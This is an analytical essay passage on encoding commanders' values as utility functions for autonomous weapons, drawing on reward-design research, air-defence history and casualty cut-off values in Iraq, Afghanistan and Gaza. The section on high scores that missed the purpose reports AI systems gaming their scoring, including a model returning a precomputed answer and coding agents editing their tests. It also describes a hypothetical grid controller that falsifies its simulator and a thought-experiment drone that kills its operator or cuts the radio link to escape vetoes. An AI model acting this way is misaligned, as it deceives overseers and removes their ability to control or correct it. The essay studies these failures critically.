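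Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −90. Then p, the break-even probability of success, is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway through a trip, a car on 10-kilometre trips would travel 95 kilometres per crash. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designers would have to set the penalty at about a million points. Without the conversion into kilometres, it is hard to see how lenient a penalty of 90 is, because it is nine times the reward.

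Under even the strictest of the nine functions, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be rated acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk drivers' crash rate roughly from published figures. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, so road standards do not apply to it.

The audit covered research projects and measured their functions, not their driving. Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties small, since a large one can teach software that is still learning to drive never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Less reassuringly, all eight teams that described how they chose their numbers had adjusted the function by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. This probably catches blatant faults,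 but it can fit the numbers to the test track and leave their effects elsewhere unknown.

A commander's staff could use the same kind of conversion. With a death at half a point and time at 2 points a minute, the convoy's function treats one bystander's death as equal to 15 seconds of delay. A commander who might approve "0.5" on a form would hardly accept that trade. The conversion cannot reveal an unlisted attribute, because there is no number to convert. Knox and colleagues treat missing attributes as a separate warning sign and repeat an earlier observation that an omission "implicitly expresses indifference".

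### High scores that missed the purpose

Recent AI systems have also found ways to score well without doing what people wanted. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a faster program, found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. When METR asked whether such a plan matched the user's intention, the model said that it did not. A system can therefore understand what a user intends and still not pursue it. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Zhong and colleagues of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work.

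Marklund and colleagues imagine the same behaviour in software that manages a power grid. The designers reward it for preventing outages and for passing regular simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading passes a safety limit, so the software loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes improve its record but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

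A weapon could have a similar weakness if its score depended on its own damage reports. Elands and colleagues insist that a machine must never change its goal function, but that rule would not prevent this, because the function would stay as the commander wrote it and only the reports fed into it would be false. An independent source for the damage reports would help, but would mean waiting for them.

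### A drone that never flew and a simulated dogfight

The most famous military illustration is a hypothetical story about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. In the story, the drone killed its operator for refusing permission for some strikes. After training that penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower instead. News reports presented the story as a simulated test, but Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said it was a thought experiment from outside the military and the Air Force had never run it, so the story is no evidence about how any real drone behaves.

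An operator's veto can become an obstacle for a drone that is rewarded for each site it strikes. Suppose the drone earns 10 points per site, there are ten sites, and the operator would refuse three of them. Obeying earns 70 points, and getting rid of the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that plan's score to 50, but cutting the radio link still earns 100. If only authorised strikes earn points, silencing the operator gains nothing. Correcting the definition of success works better here than adding a penalty for each kind of misbehaviour. The scenario also requires a drone that understands its own chain of command and can choose to attack it, which a designer need not allow.

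The AlphaDogfight Trials took place only in simulation. DARPA ran them to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat, according to DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams took part, and in the final, in August 2020, an agent called Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 instructor pilot by five fights to none. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) describes Falco pursuing shots very aggressively in the earlier rounds, "up to head-on charges".

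According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the simulation left out two training rules, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and to shoot from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail. Both aircraft, including the one flown by the human, routinely broke these limits. A missing penalty for the risk of collision might explain the charges, but the article does not list the terms of Falco's reward, so it is unclear whether that reward penalised near collisions.

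Heron did try to eliminate one unwanted behaviour for the final. In earlier trials, its agents had flown below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations. The pilot tried to exploit this earlier weakness in the last fight by taking the combat to low altitude, but Falco stayed above the limit.

It is also unclear whether the head-on passes were a fault. The training rules would not apply in real combat, and the defeated pilot said that he would love an autonomous aircraft to take such shots in a war. A collision has different consequences when nobody is on board, so a reward that suits an uncrewed aircraft could be wrong for the same software performing the same manoeuvre in a crewed one.

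DeMay and colleagues, who built the simulation and a set of practice opponents, were concerned that giving agents extra points for moves experts consider good often encourages behaviour nobody intended, even though it can speed up learning. To reduce the need for such points, they mostly let the agents learn by fighting older versions of themselves in gradually harder tasks.

### Treating the stated function as evidence

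If designers cannot be sure of their numbers, a machine could treat the numbers as a clue to what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should ask which intentions would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this function for the environments she had in mind. In symbols,

P(stated | intended) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value that the intended function assigns to the behaviour the stated function would produce in the designer's test environment, and β is the designer's assumed skill at writing functions. The machine then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate how likely each possible intention is, given the stated function.

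"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test map contains no lava, so she forgets to include it in the reward function. The robot is later used on a map that is 5 percent lava. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through the lava. One that uses inverse reward design works out that a penalty for lava would have made no difference on the test map, so the missing penalty is not evidence that the designer considers lava safe. It then plans for the worst of the plausible intentions and goes around.

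Applied to the convoy, this means that if every exercise took place in empty desert, the machine should treat the weight on bystanders as unknown. It might consider three values:

| Points deducted per death | Route P | Route Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 580 |
| 10 | 560 | 280 |
| 50 | 560 | −920 |

Route P still scores 560 in the worst case, so the machine takes it. The caution has to come from the rule for choosing, not from the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a machine that maximises its average score over all the possible functions behaves exactly as if it had one function with average weights.

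The method worked well in the simplest experiments, where the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain. The robot also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings. It did much less well when software had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it then had to infer the designer's intentions from those categories instead of the raw readings. The literal robot also did worse in that case, since the software sometimes mistook lava for a target. Weapons often classify sensor data in this way, and when the classifier labels a bystander a combatant, the label gives the machine no indication of the error.

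Most of the extra calculation can take place before the mission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call planning a bottleneck, since the machine has to work out how it would have behaved on the test map under many possible functions. During the mission, it only has to score each option under several functions instead of one. With 100 functions and 1,000 routes, that is 100,000 scores, which may be manageable for a convoy but not for a small interceptor with a modest computer. A bigger drawback is that worst-case planning also avoids good things the designer never mentioned, such as a new bypass that appears on none of the exercise maps.

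*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting the designer write a separate function for each environment. The machine then infers what she wants from all of them together. A commander could write one set of numbers for the desert, one for the town and one for the harbour, instead of finding a single set that suits all three. This would take more of her staff's time beforehand, but it would give the machine her view of more situations.

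### Asking, keeping still and settling for less

A machine that is uncertain about its utility function could also ask the commander before acting. Suppose that firing gains 100 points if she would approve and loses 100 if she would not, and that the machine estimates a 60 percent chance that she would approve. Firing at once is worth 20 points on average, and holding fire is worth nothing. Asking is worth 60 points if the answer is reliable and immediate, because the machine then fires only when it should. Asking is therefore better as long as the delay destroys less than two-thirds of that value. A patrol boat that has followed a suspicious vessel for an hour can easily wait for an answer, but if a missile is nine seconds away, almost all of the value would be lost before the commander understood the question.

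Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can benefit from an incomplete objective by watching the machine and replacing the objective at regular intervals. The machine must not waste resources, and each new objective must contain the attributes that matter most at that moment. An objective is then reliable only within a safe distance of the state for which the person wrote it. If the machine changes the world at speed e and the person steps in every d seconds, e × d must not exceed that distance. If the safe distance is 10 units, the person must step in every ten seconds when the machine moves 1 unit a second, and every tenth of a second when it moves 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as a requirement that the robot not change the world too quickly for people to react, which a system acting at machine speed cannot meet.

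Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy doesn't require anyone to monitor the machine. If the machine leaves every unlisted attribute exactly as it found it, any gain in its score is a real gain. This would have kept the convoy out of the town. But they regard it as difficult to make a machine avoid changing things that nobody has named, and few military operations leave everything else as it was.

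Another approach is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. In the earlier illustration, 1 route in 200 was deadly and all the deadly ones scored above 560. Suppose that the machine looks at routes in random order and stops at the first that scores at least 550, and that a fifth of the harmless routes reach that level. The chance that it stops at a deadly one is

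0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.2) ≈ 2.5 percent

A machine that examined 1,000 routes and took the best would almost certainly pick a deadly one. The satisficing machine usually stops after about five routes, which saves time, and it gives up at most 10 points compared with the best harmless route. But satisficing fails to prevent a deadly choice if the commander sets the threshold slightly above what harmless routes can score. At 570 points, for example, no harmless route qualifies, so the machine will search until it finds a deadly one.

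Marklund and colleagues offer some theoretical support for limiting how strongly a machine optimises. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, even a little information about the designer's values can produce better results than an uninformed policy if the machine optimises gently enough. Their method penalises the machine for moving away from a safe starting policy, much as developers train a language model for a task without letting it drift far from its original behaviour. They prove that a suitable amount of restraint exists but don't show how to find it.

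### Rehearsing in simulation

Simulated tests are run before battle, so they take up no time during it. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes testing air-combat software first in a digital environment, then on the X-62A, a modified aircraft used to explore AI behaviour quickly, and finally in uncrewed flights for final validation. Simulation is also much faster than flying. Heron trained Falco through billions of simulated dogfights in about five weeks.

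If 3,000 independent simulated missions produce no wrongful attack, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, since at that rate there would be only a 5 percent chance of a clean record (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But the figure applies only to the mix of situations in the simulator. If the simulated town has no people in it, 3,000 clean runs don't show how the convoy would act around people. The testers would also need to judge the missions by something other than the utility function, such as the verdicts of officers who had watched them, because otherwise they would confirm only that the system follows its utility function.

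An enemy can create situations that the testers missed by looking for what Aliman and Kester call ethical adversarial examples, which include cases where the utility function gives a high score to an act most people would condemn. An enemy who learned that the convoy's function rewarded speed and ignored bystanders could block every road except the one through the town. Testers can search for such cases too, and have more time to do so before a war than during it, but each repair requires another round of tests.

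### How much room a narrow task leaves

Supporters of preset values can reply that most of these faults arise only in machines with many possible actions. A gun that defends a ship in open water can shoot at one of a few incoming objects or hold its fire. It cannot change its own damage reports or find a shortcut through a town. If each option has a 1-in-200 chance of a serious harm that the utility function does not score, the chance that at least one option has such a harm is about 1.5 percent with three options and 99 percent with a thousand. The attributes left out of the utility function also cannot fall far, so the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is little reason for concern here. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of machines exploiting their objectives were harmless and that designers could usually fix the objective.

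This reply is strong for some tasks, but a system with few options can still cause many different consequences. An air defence battery protecting a town chooses among only a few interceptions, but each drops wreckage on different streets. Narrow tasks also leave room for factual errors. Patriot missile batteries have shot down friendly aircraft while performing only air defence. Driving to a destination is also a fairly narrow task, yet seven of the nine functions that Knox and colleagues tested scored a crash above staying parked.

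The reply is also of limited use to DeWees and colleagues, who would apply their method to strategic decisions too. A campaign planner can move whole formations, cut off a city's water or provoke a neighbouring state, and no list of attributes is likely to cover all the consequences. At that level people usually have hours or days to examine a plan, so the machine could propose routes and leave the choice to them. The difficult cases are in between, such as using a swarm of armed drones over a city, where there are thousands of possible plans and only seconds to choose one.

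## Numbers fixed in advance in military practice

Armed forces already fix numbers in advance for two tasks that resemble the defence of a city against a swarm. Air defenders decide which incoming weapons should get the most interceptors, and planners of air strikes decide how many expected civilian deaths an officer may accept without asking a superior. Neither practice uses a full utility function. In air defence, as in the proposal, a computer acts on the settings within seconds. The limits on civilian deaths share the proposal's subject, because they put a figure on the trade-off that commanders find hardest to state.

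### Dividing interceptors among threats

Operations researchers call the first task the weapon-target assignment problem. A defender with too few interceptors wants to share them out so that the expected loss is as small as possible:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of what threat j would destroy, pᵢⱼ is the chance that an interceptor of type i stops threat j, and xᵢⱼ is the number of type i interceptors fired at it. A threat gets through only if every interceptor misses, so the product is its chance of getting through if the misses are independent.

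In an invented example, two missiles are heading for two places, one worth 10 points and the other worth v. The defenders have three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success. The expected losses are:

| Interceptors for first and second place | Expected loss | If v = 0.5 | If v = 5 | If v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 0.27 + v | **0.77** | 5.27 | 20.27 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.9 + 0.3v | 1.05 | **2.40** | 6.90 |
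| 1 and 2 | 3 + 0.09v | 3.05 | 3.45 | **4.80** |

Moving the third interceptor from the first place to the second raises the expected loss at the first by 0.63 points and lowers it at the second by 0.7v. The second place therefore gets an interceptor only if v exceeds 0.9. If 900 people live in the first place and 80 in the second, and the values are proportional to population, v is about 0.89 and the 80 people get no defence. A commander might well reject this allocation, but she would have to notice it before the attack.

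The allocation stays the same for any v between 0.9 and 10 points, so v doesn't need to be measured precisely and could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the result. The allocation also depends on the interceptors' success rate. If each one works only half the time, the second place should get one only if v exceeds 2.5, and a computer that still assumes a rate of 0.7 will defend places that it should leave undefended. The formula also leaves out damage from wreckage falling on streets and the need to keep interceptors for the next attack, unless somebody adds them.

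Israel's Iron Dome uses a crude version of this reasoning. It does not intercept rockets predicted to land on open ground, in effect giving that ground a value of zero. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general Deptula notes that Iron Dome has a completely autonomous defensive mode and that the Phalanx gun has defended ships automatically for decades. He thinks it possible to write algorithms that deal with ethical issues "at the speed of conflict". These defences show that armed forces will trust machines with very fast decisions, but such systems, like the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, seldom have to weigh one life against another.

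Crews of American warships with the Aegis combat system, such as the Carney, enter their preferences as "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about things the ship can measure, such as a radar contact's speed, altitude, range and heading, and whether it answers an identification signal. Some statements label contacts, and others make the system recommend a shot or, in the most automatic setting, fire unless someone stops it. The captain can switch statements on and off as the threat changes.

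No doctrine statement gives a value for a sailor or an airliner, but the conditions for firing imply one. Suppose a crew lowers the minimum speed for automatic fire. The ship will now stop some slower missiles it would have missed, but it is also slightly more likely to shoot at a friendly jet. If the change would stop one more missile for every two friendly jets shot down, a captain who approves it has judged a missile hit to be at least twice as bad as the loss of a jet. Because Aegis doctrine sets conditions rather than explicit values, it is closer to the hard limits of Arkin's governor than to a table of weights, and captains have found it usable at sea. They can also rewrite it the same day, whereas a legislature could not revise an ethical goal function that quickly.

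### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, a British Tornado and its two crew members were lost in March, and an American F/A-18 and its pilot on 2 April. An American F-16 also fired on the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none caused damage or deaths. Patriot had no general air-defence task in that war, only missile defence and protecting itself against missiles that home in on radars. The software misidentified one friendly aircraft as a radar-seeking missile and another as a ballistic missile.

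The board found three main shortfalls. The electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links with other radars and sometimes even with their own headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that, after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* says that the British blamed the Tornado's faulty identification equipment, while an unofficial account blamed Patriot's classification.

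The Patriot procedure went wrong because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period in which Patriot engaged nine missiles. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile:

| | Enemy missiles | Friendly flights | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
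| The attack the procedure was meant for | 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 percent |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 41 | 82 percent |

Firing at every alarm is sensible in the first case and reckless in the second, even if the crew places the same values on aircraft and defended towns in both. With 82 percent of alarms false, firing makes sense only if letting a missile through is more than about 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The designers had in effect built an assumption about the number of missiles into the firing rule, and the rule stayed in use after the assumption was no longer true.

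A better statement of the commander's values would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had labelled it a missile. A penalty for losing friendly aircraft would have applied only if the software had also reported how doubtful that label was.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training. That remedy suits a battery that rarely faces missile attack, but it would work less well in a saturation attack, which is why the designers had made Patriot automatic. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists information and training among the conditions for such control. Patriot crews had a person at the console, but they had too little information and training.

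### Estimating how many civilians a strike will kill

Limits on civilian deaths depend on a forecast, which the US military calls a collateral damage estimate. According to Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003), planners in the Iraq invasion used a computer model to find the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day that would have the desired effect on a target with the fewest civilian casualties. They did this months ahead for planned targets and very quickly for targets that appeared during the war. Lawyers then reviewed the result.

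The estimate changed how the Air Force attacked. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's high-value targeting when the invasion began, told Salon (*When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?*, 2007) that about 300 targets were first estimated to involve more than 30 civilian deaths each. Planners cut the number of such targets to about 25 by changing bomb sizes, fuzes and angles. If the estimates were even roughly right, this was a large benefit, and nobody had to say what a life was worth. But 30 was also the threshold for needing Washington's approval, so a planner who had reduced an estimate from 60 to 29 had less reason to reduce it further.

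The estimates were poor. Garlasco recalled using historical census figures, and he later told Defense Daily that old data had given the models a built-in bias. If a district's population has doubled since the census, a strike estimated to kill 15 people will kill about 30 on average, and an officer with a limit of 20 can approve it in good faith.

Comparing estimates with outcomes would have exposed such errors, but the military seldom did so. Advocates for civilians told Salon in 2007 that it rarely assessed the results thoroughly afterwards. Garlasco told Defense Daily more than a decade later that, since ground investigations had stopped in 2015, nobody checked anticipated deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates its method, but that statistics on a single tool's effectiveness are generally impractical because many other factors affect civilian deaths.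 Larry Lewis, who had co-written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He considered such statistics practical and necessary because he and his colleagues had seen differences between predicted and actual harm. Lewis has the better argument, because although isolating one tool's contribution is hard, it is much easier to find out whether strikes with an estimate of five deaths kill five people on average.

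An estimate can be wrong by far more than a factor of two. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State group (ISIS) had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, according to Defense Daily, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. His mistake seems to have come from bad information rather than unacceptable values.

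In the fastest cases, planners often made no formal estimate. Col. Gary Crowder, deputy director of the American air operations centre in Qatar, told Salon that aircraft supporting troops under fire caused most of the civilian deaths, because there was no time for a full assessment and often little information about who was nearby. Such strikes far outnumbered the planned ones. The numbers set in advance therefore had the most influence where people had time to think, while the argument from machine speed requires nearly the reverse. A machine that could estimate civilian harm in seconds might be able to apply the numbers to urgent strikes too, if it had the information that the troops lacked.

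### The casualty cut-off value

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV, is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander must ask a higher authority to approve a strike. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* that it was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", though both its defenders and its critics have described it as a limit on killing. The value does not determine whether a strike is lawful, since a strike below it must still pass the test of proportionality.

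Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against ISIS, traced the idea of fixing numbers in advance to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. He told Defense Daily that a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and a general wanted to strike, but a military lawyer objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, held a conference to agree on numbers beforehand, so that a commander with a value of six could proceed against a target with four people nearby.

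The disagreement that night was about who the four people were. With a cut-off value of six, the strike could have gone ahead without settling that question. Gersten says the cut-off was meant mainly to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders, so on his account it was partly a permission from the beginning. Salon instead traces the system to a 1991 American strike on a Baghdad bunker that killed about 288 people sheltering there. Gen. Norman Schwarzkopf then reviewed every proposed target himself and reportedly called off some strikes. The two accounts are compatible, because a rule that commanders must seek approval above a certain number also lets them proceed without it below that number.

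In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the value was 30. Above it, a strike needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or, in some accounts, President George W. Bush. Drawing on an internal military briefing, Gordon (2003) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and Washington approved them all. Garlasco told Salon that Washington approved all but two of about 25, sparing buildings that housed foreign journalists. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that there were 24 to 28 such targets and that the military hit 20 of them. The counts conflict, perhaps because the sources counted at different stages, but in each one most of the strikes above the threshold went ahead.

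Later values varied by war, year and target. Officials told Military Times (2016) that the military had loosened its rules for strikes against ISIS since the previous autumn, allowing up to 10 expected civilian casualties in certain areas. They said it had also given the commander in the field more authority to approve such strikes. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last a few hours.

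| War | Reported cut-off value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Human Rights Watch, Gordon, Salon |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, around 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times; BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, early in the war against ISIS | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | About 10 in some areas | Military Times |
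| US doctrine from 2018 | None | Defense Daily |

An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) gives a political explanation for the differences: deaths from air strikes damaged American relations with the Afghan government, so the value there was zero, whereas the Pentagon saw ISIS as a greater threat. The differences did not reflect a belief that an Afghan life was worth more than an Iraqi one. Two forces could also apply different standards in the same country. Salon reported that in 2007 NATO would not carry out a planned strike in Afghanistan if it had reason to expect a single civilian death, while the separate American counterterrorism force had looser rules, although American aircraft flew almost all the strikes for both.

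### Ceiling or price

A single cut-off value for a whole war is a ceiling for approval. Like any cap, it implies a rate at which military gain is traded against civilian deaths, but nobody has declared how many deaths a particular target is worth. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that no table in law or doctrine equates a tank with two civilian casualties or a command post with five.

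Once the value varied with the target, however, it began to resemble such a table. Gersten gave the examples of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Officials described to Military Times a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. These figures still determined only who could approve a strike, but in daily use an operator could treat them as settling whether the deaths were acceptable. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that a drone operator, when asked how his team judged whether too many civilians were present, had answered that if the number was under 10, "we're good to take the shot".

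Even if the cut-off value represented the number of civilian deaths a target would justify, it would leave out the chance that the strike achieves its purpose. During the invasion of Iraq, for example, American planners located Iraqi leaders partly through their satellite phones, whose positions were accurate only to within 100 metres, while the bombs typically landed within 13 metres of their aim point. Human Rights Watch found that one strike in Basra, meant for Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali", killed 17 civilians. Al-Majid survived, and coalition forces captured him that August.

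Suppose a commander would accept 30 civilian deaths to be certain of killing such a man. If there is only a 20 percent chance that he is in the building, the same trade-off allows her to accept six:

0.2 × 30 = 6

For 17 expected deaths, she would need to be at least 57 percent sure. A cut-off value of 30 allows the strike in either case, because it depends only on the number of deaths. With a utility function, someone would have to enter the probability and multiply. This is probably the best evidence for DeWees and colleagues from American practice, though it also depends on an honest estimate of the 20 percent. Human Rights Watch notes that commanders kept ordering such strikes throughout the invasion, although the strikes repeatedly missed their targets.

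### Whether the cut-off values protected civilians

Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the value was lower. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought that having a value at least forced commanders to discuss acceptable harm before a campaign. Both claims are plausible, but the first is hard to establish from the wars themselves because the military raised its values against ISIS as the fighting moved into cities such as Ramadi, where more civilians would probably have died under any value.

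A low value did not guarantee that no civilians would die. In March 2015, when the value was zero, an American strike on an ISIS checkpoint near Hatra, in northern Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child. A low value could also help the enemy. A former senior official told BuzzFeed News that if a president publicly rules out strikes with civilians present, militants will never travel without a woman and a child in the car. Deptula argued in Defense Daily that the zero value went well beyond what the law required and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. His argument depends on how much longer the war lasted because of the restriction, but he does not estimate this.

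The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "effective or useful". Planners still estimated civilian harm, but there was no longer a standard number above which they had to seek approval. In August 2022, the department released a broader Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan on the orders of Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin (CIVIC and the Stimson Center, 2024). Garlasco described that general approach as a cycle running from training and planning to investigation and amends. In 2025, the Pentagon's new leadership moved to close offices that carried out the plan.

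The American military moved away from using a single number well before DeWees and colleagues proposed putting numbers into machines. Its experience is evidence against crude thresholds applied to unverified estimates more than against numbers in general, because it never tried using a model to weigh probable deaths against the probable gain and then checking the results.

### The limits reported in Gaza

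The most disputed recent numbers come from Israel's war in Gaza, where intelligence software helped produce targets. Kingsley (2024) reports in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel began, the Israeli military issued an order letting mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

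*'Lavender'*, an earlier report by Abraham published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, where it had previously allowed none for low-ranking targets. The copy of the article held by the AI Incident Database also reports that the army authorised killing more than 100 civilians to assassinate a single commander. If these accounts are right, the number of civilian deaths allowed rose with the target's rank.

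Lavender, the system in the article's title, reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they resembled known militants. Fortune (2024) summarises the officers' claims that up to 37,000 people were on its list at one point, that the army knew the system was about 90 percent accurate, and that people barely checked the names. If that accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were not militants. A strike on one of them could stay within the limit of 15 and still have no military advantage.

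The count of bystanders was also doubtful. The +972 article says that automated software miscalculated the number of non-combatants present. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* relays the Times' finding that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk. As with the old census data in Iraq, an officer's estimate could fall within the limit while the strike killed far more people than the limit allowed.

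The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. According to The Forward, it acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but said that its methods had consistently followed the law. In an earlier reply to The Guardian, the IDF said that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and equipment among civilians. It also described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents this description alongside the officers' accounts.

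RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems. The change of rules is not in dispute, but the evidence for the exact limits and the software's role comes mainly from anonymous testimony. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. These deaths are consistent with high limits, but faulty estimates or crowded buildings could also explain them.

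Nobody has shown that a machine in Gaza applied these limits and fired by itself. People set the limits and approved the strikes. The reported order still bears on the proposal, because deciding beforehand is supposed to allow calm reflection. An army that sets its limits within hours of a massacre has decided before each strike, but not calmly. If a utility function had controlled the strikes, someone could have changed the weight on bystanders just as quickly, and every machine would have applied the new weight at once. Forbidding machines to alter their own function would not have prevented this, because a person would have made the change.

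This case also partly supports the use of explicit numbers, because an order with a time and a figure gives investigators something specific to look for. The Times' reporters could question officials about a limit of 20 in a way that they could not have questioned an instruction to avoid excessive harm. But the public learned about the order more than 14 months after it took effect, and BuzzFeed News reports that cut-off values are traditionally secret too. A recorded number therefore makes a commander accountable only to those who may see the record.

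### When the limit is reached

American commanders could ask for an exception to a cut-off value. Gersten told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke Austin, who then headed Central Command, to request a value of 15, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. Gersten concluded that when the number got in the way, commanders went back to their own judgement of proportionality. Austin's consistent approval could mean that Gersten's requests were always sound or that the review had become a formality. Determining which would require examining the strikes as well as the approvals.

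Either way, a person was considering the particular strike when the preset number no longer seemed right. A machine with only seconds to act has no time to consult a general, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it will stop at the limit, and perhaps let a target like Mullah Omar escape, or exceed the limit when the target scores highly enough. If it always stops, the limit is stricter than any that American commanders worked under. If it can exceed the limit, no person approves the exceptions, and the only check on them is the value that someone gave the target before the mission.

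## Whether a decision made beforehand is still the commander's own

Suppose that a machine exceeds a casualty limit because the target scores highly enough, and ten civilians die. Investigators find in the record the target's value, the weight on bystanders and the name of the commander who chose both. DeWees and colleagues would hold the commander responsible, because each trade-off leads back to a person. But showing that she entered the numbers doesn't establish that she is to blame for the deaths, still less that she decided on the attack. Someone can be to blame for harm she didn't decide on, as when a woman lets a dangerous dog off its lead and it bites a child. DeWees and colleagues promise more than someone to blame, because they claim that the machine will act on the commander's own judgement.

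### A directive signed before the mission

Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to speak for themselves. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adapts the idea to machines that must act when nobody can intervene. Events may move too fast for a person, or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. For these periods a commander would sign an "advance control directive" with nine parts:

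1. a general description of the system, including its sensors and weaknesses
2. the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can work
3. the types of mission that the directive authorises
4. the laws and policies that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for what, separating functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised
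7. safety procedures
8. plans for recovering a damaged machine
9. the records that the machine must keep for a later review

A utility function would belong in the fifth part. Devitt does not require numbers there, but she expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people and to spell out many more options. One of her examples is a value trade-off in which a close look at the enemy may be worth the loss of a small drone.

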